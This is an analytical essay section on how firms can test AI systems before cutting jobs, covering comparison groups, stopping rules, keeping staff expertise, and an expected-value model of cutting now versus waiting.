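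Comparison groups have the best evidence behind them of all these methods. METR's first trial revealed a slowdown that the programmers had missed, and economists used the Indiana counties that kept their caseworkers to separate the new system's effect from the recession's. State officials could have made a similar comparison after the first 12 counties, but they expanded the system without doing so.

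A stopping rule is meant to prevent that. It states in advance which result will end the trial and who will decide. A call centre might agree to return the work to people if total staff time per customer after three months is not at least 15% lower than in the comparison group. Someone other than the person who proposed the system should make the decision.

The cases give only indirect support for stopping rules. Tesla's public production target worked rather like one. Frimpong's withdrawal procedure starts with a written threshold, but Frimpong doesn't test it. A rule may also make withdrawal less embarrassing, because an executive who follows it is keeping to the plan.

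A badly designed rule will stop good systems by chance. If a deployer checks new data each month, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46). Requiring two bad months in a row would reduce this to less than 3%, but delay the response to a real failure by a month. For a system that can cause serious harm, a single bad result may have to be enough to stop it.

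Any such rule depends on measuring the right thing. The call-centre bot described earlier would have passed a rule based on closed calls, though it saved little work. The deployer has to count all the time people spend on the job, including corrections, repeat calls and supervision, and follow each case until its problems have had time to appear, which would have taken months at the Finnish company.

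More than half of human-resources leaders in a survey reported by People Matters said that AI had needed significantly more human oversight than they expected. Experts told Bussewitz that companies often document procedures such as bookkeeping and data processing poorly, so somebody has to watch people work before deciding what a system must replace. But organisations decide how many people to let go before they understand what the work requires, Gartner analyst Caitlyn McDonough said, according to SmarterArticles.

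Finally, a deployer needs enough skilled people to take the work back. Boeing still had its mechanics, and Ford found veteran engineers to hire. The Finnish company shows the danger of relying on one expert. If each expert independently has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year, a company with one expert has a 20% chance of losing all its expertise that year, and a company with three has a 0.8% chance (0.2³). In practice, an unpopular decision about the system may drive out several experts at once.

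Those people also need practice. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short time in every shift, or train on a simulator if that isn't possible. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training should cover general problem-solving as well as fixed responses. Bainbridge also wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously", because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until it is out of control. An office program could apply this by leaving a field blank when the right value is unclear, instead of filling in a likely one.

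Keeping people in practice costs money, and it isn't always worth it. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that some skills become obsolete and that maintaining them would be wasteful. The accountants' skills were not obsolete, because the accountants were still legally responsible for the results.

### Should a firm cut jobs now or wait?

A firm that tests a good system before cutting jobs loses the savings it could have made during the test. Suppose that over one year a job cut saves $6 million if the system works and loses $9 million if it doesn't. If the firm instead spends six months finding out whether the system works, and cuts the jobs only if it does, it can still save $3 million in the remaining half-year.

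If *p* is the chance that the system works, cutting now is worth 6*p* − 9(1 − *p*), or 15*p* − 9, in millions of dollars, and waiting is worth 3*p*. Cutting now is therefore better only if *p* is above 75%. The threshold is this high because a firm that waits gives up $3 million if the system works but avoids a $9 million loss if it fails.

A firm can easily miss this if it asks only whether the cut is likely to pay. Cutting now has a positive expected value whenever *p* is above 60%, but waiting has a higher expected value when *p* is between 60% and 75%.

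Now suppose the firm believes *p* is 85% when it should be 70%. It expects to make $3.75 million by cutting now and $2.55 million by waiting, so it cuts. At 70%, cutting now is worth $1.5 million and waiting $2.1 million, so the firm's overconfidence costs it $0.6 million in expectation. The system will probably still work, in which case the firm will never learn that it took a bad risk.

The 75% threshold depends on how long the test takes, what waiting costs, and how fast the technology improves.

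| Change to the example | Cutting now is better if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|
| No change | 75% |
| The test takes three months instead of six | 86% |
| Waiting costs an extra $1.2 million | 65% |
| Better AI soon fixes half of the failures, and losses build up gradually | 69% |
| Better AI soon fixes half of the failures, but the losses come at once | 75% |

With a faster test, the firm gives up only $1.5 million of savings by waiting if the system works, so it would choose to wait even at its overconfident estimate of 85%. But if waiting costs an extra $1.2 million, either to run both processes or in business lost to a rival, then cutting now is the right choice at 70%, and the firm's overconfidence does no harm.

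Faster progress in AI is harder to allow for, because it helps firms that wait as well as firms that cut staff early. Suppose that half of the systems that don't work today would work after an update in six months. Where the update works, a firm that waited saves $3 million in the second half of the year. A firm that had already cut its staff saves the same amount, but if its losses build up evenly, it has lost $4.5 million by then, so it ends the year $1.5 million down instead of $9 million. The threshold falls from 75% to 69%. But if the firm lost the whole $9 million in the first few months, because customers left or it had to pay compensation, the update helps it no more than it helps the firm that waited, and the threshold stays at 75%. Expecting better AI is therefore a reason to cut early only if the firm can limit its losses until the update arrives.

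Waiting is also worth less if the test is poor. Suppose the test passes 90% of systems that work but also 20% of those that don't, and that a failing system loses $4.5 million in the remaining half-year. When *p* is 70%, waiting is worth $1.62 million instead of $2.1 million, only slightly more than the $1.5 million from cutting now. A firm that spends six months watching closed calls may therefore gain almost nothing by waiting.

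Sometimes a firm can't learn enough without relying on the system for some real work. It could then cut a fifth of the jobs now and the rest after six months if all goes well. If the system works, this saves $3.6 million, with $1.2 million from the early cuts and $2.4 million from the later ones. If it fails, the firm loses a fifth of $9 million, or $1.8 million. With a 70% chance that the system works, the plan's expected value is $1.98 million, slightly less than waiting for a perfect unseen trial but clearly better than cutting every job at once.

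The figures above are all invented, but six months may be a realistic time to wait. In the survey reported by People Matters, 52.1% of human-resources leaders said their organisation had rehired within six months for roles it had cut, and only 2.1% had waited more than a year. But many AI-related cuts are recent, so slower reversals may not have happened yet.

Companies also seem to expect job cuts sooner than they make them. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026) found that 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year, but only 14% reported a reduction in 2026. The gap doesn't show that they had overrated AI, since some may have tested a system and sensibly decided to wait, or used it to do more work with the same staff.

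Underestimating a system can be just as expensive. If the firm in the example believes *p* is 60% when it is 85%, perhaps because it last tested the AI before a major update, it will wait and make $2.55 million in expectation instead of $3.75 million. That mistake costs $1.2 million, twice as much as the overconfident firm's.
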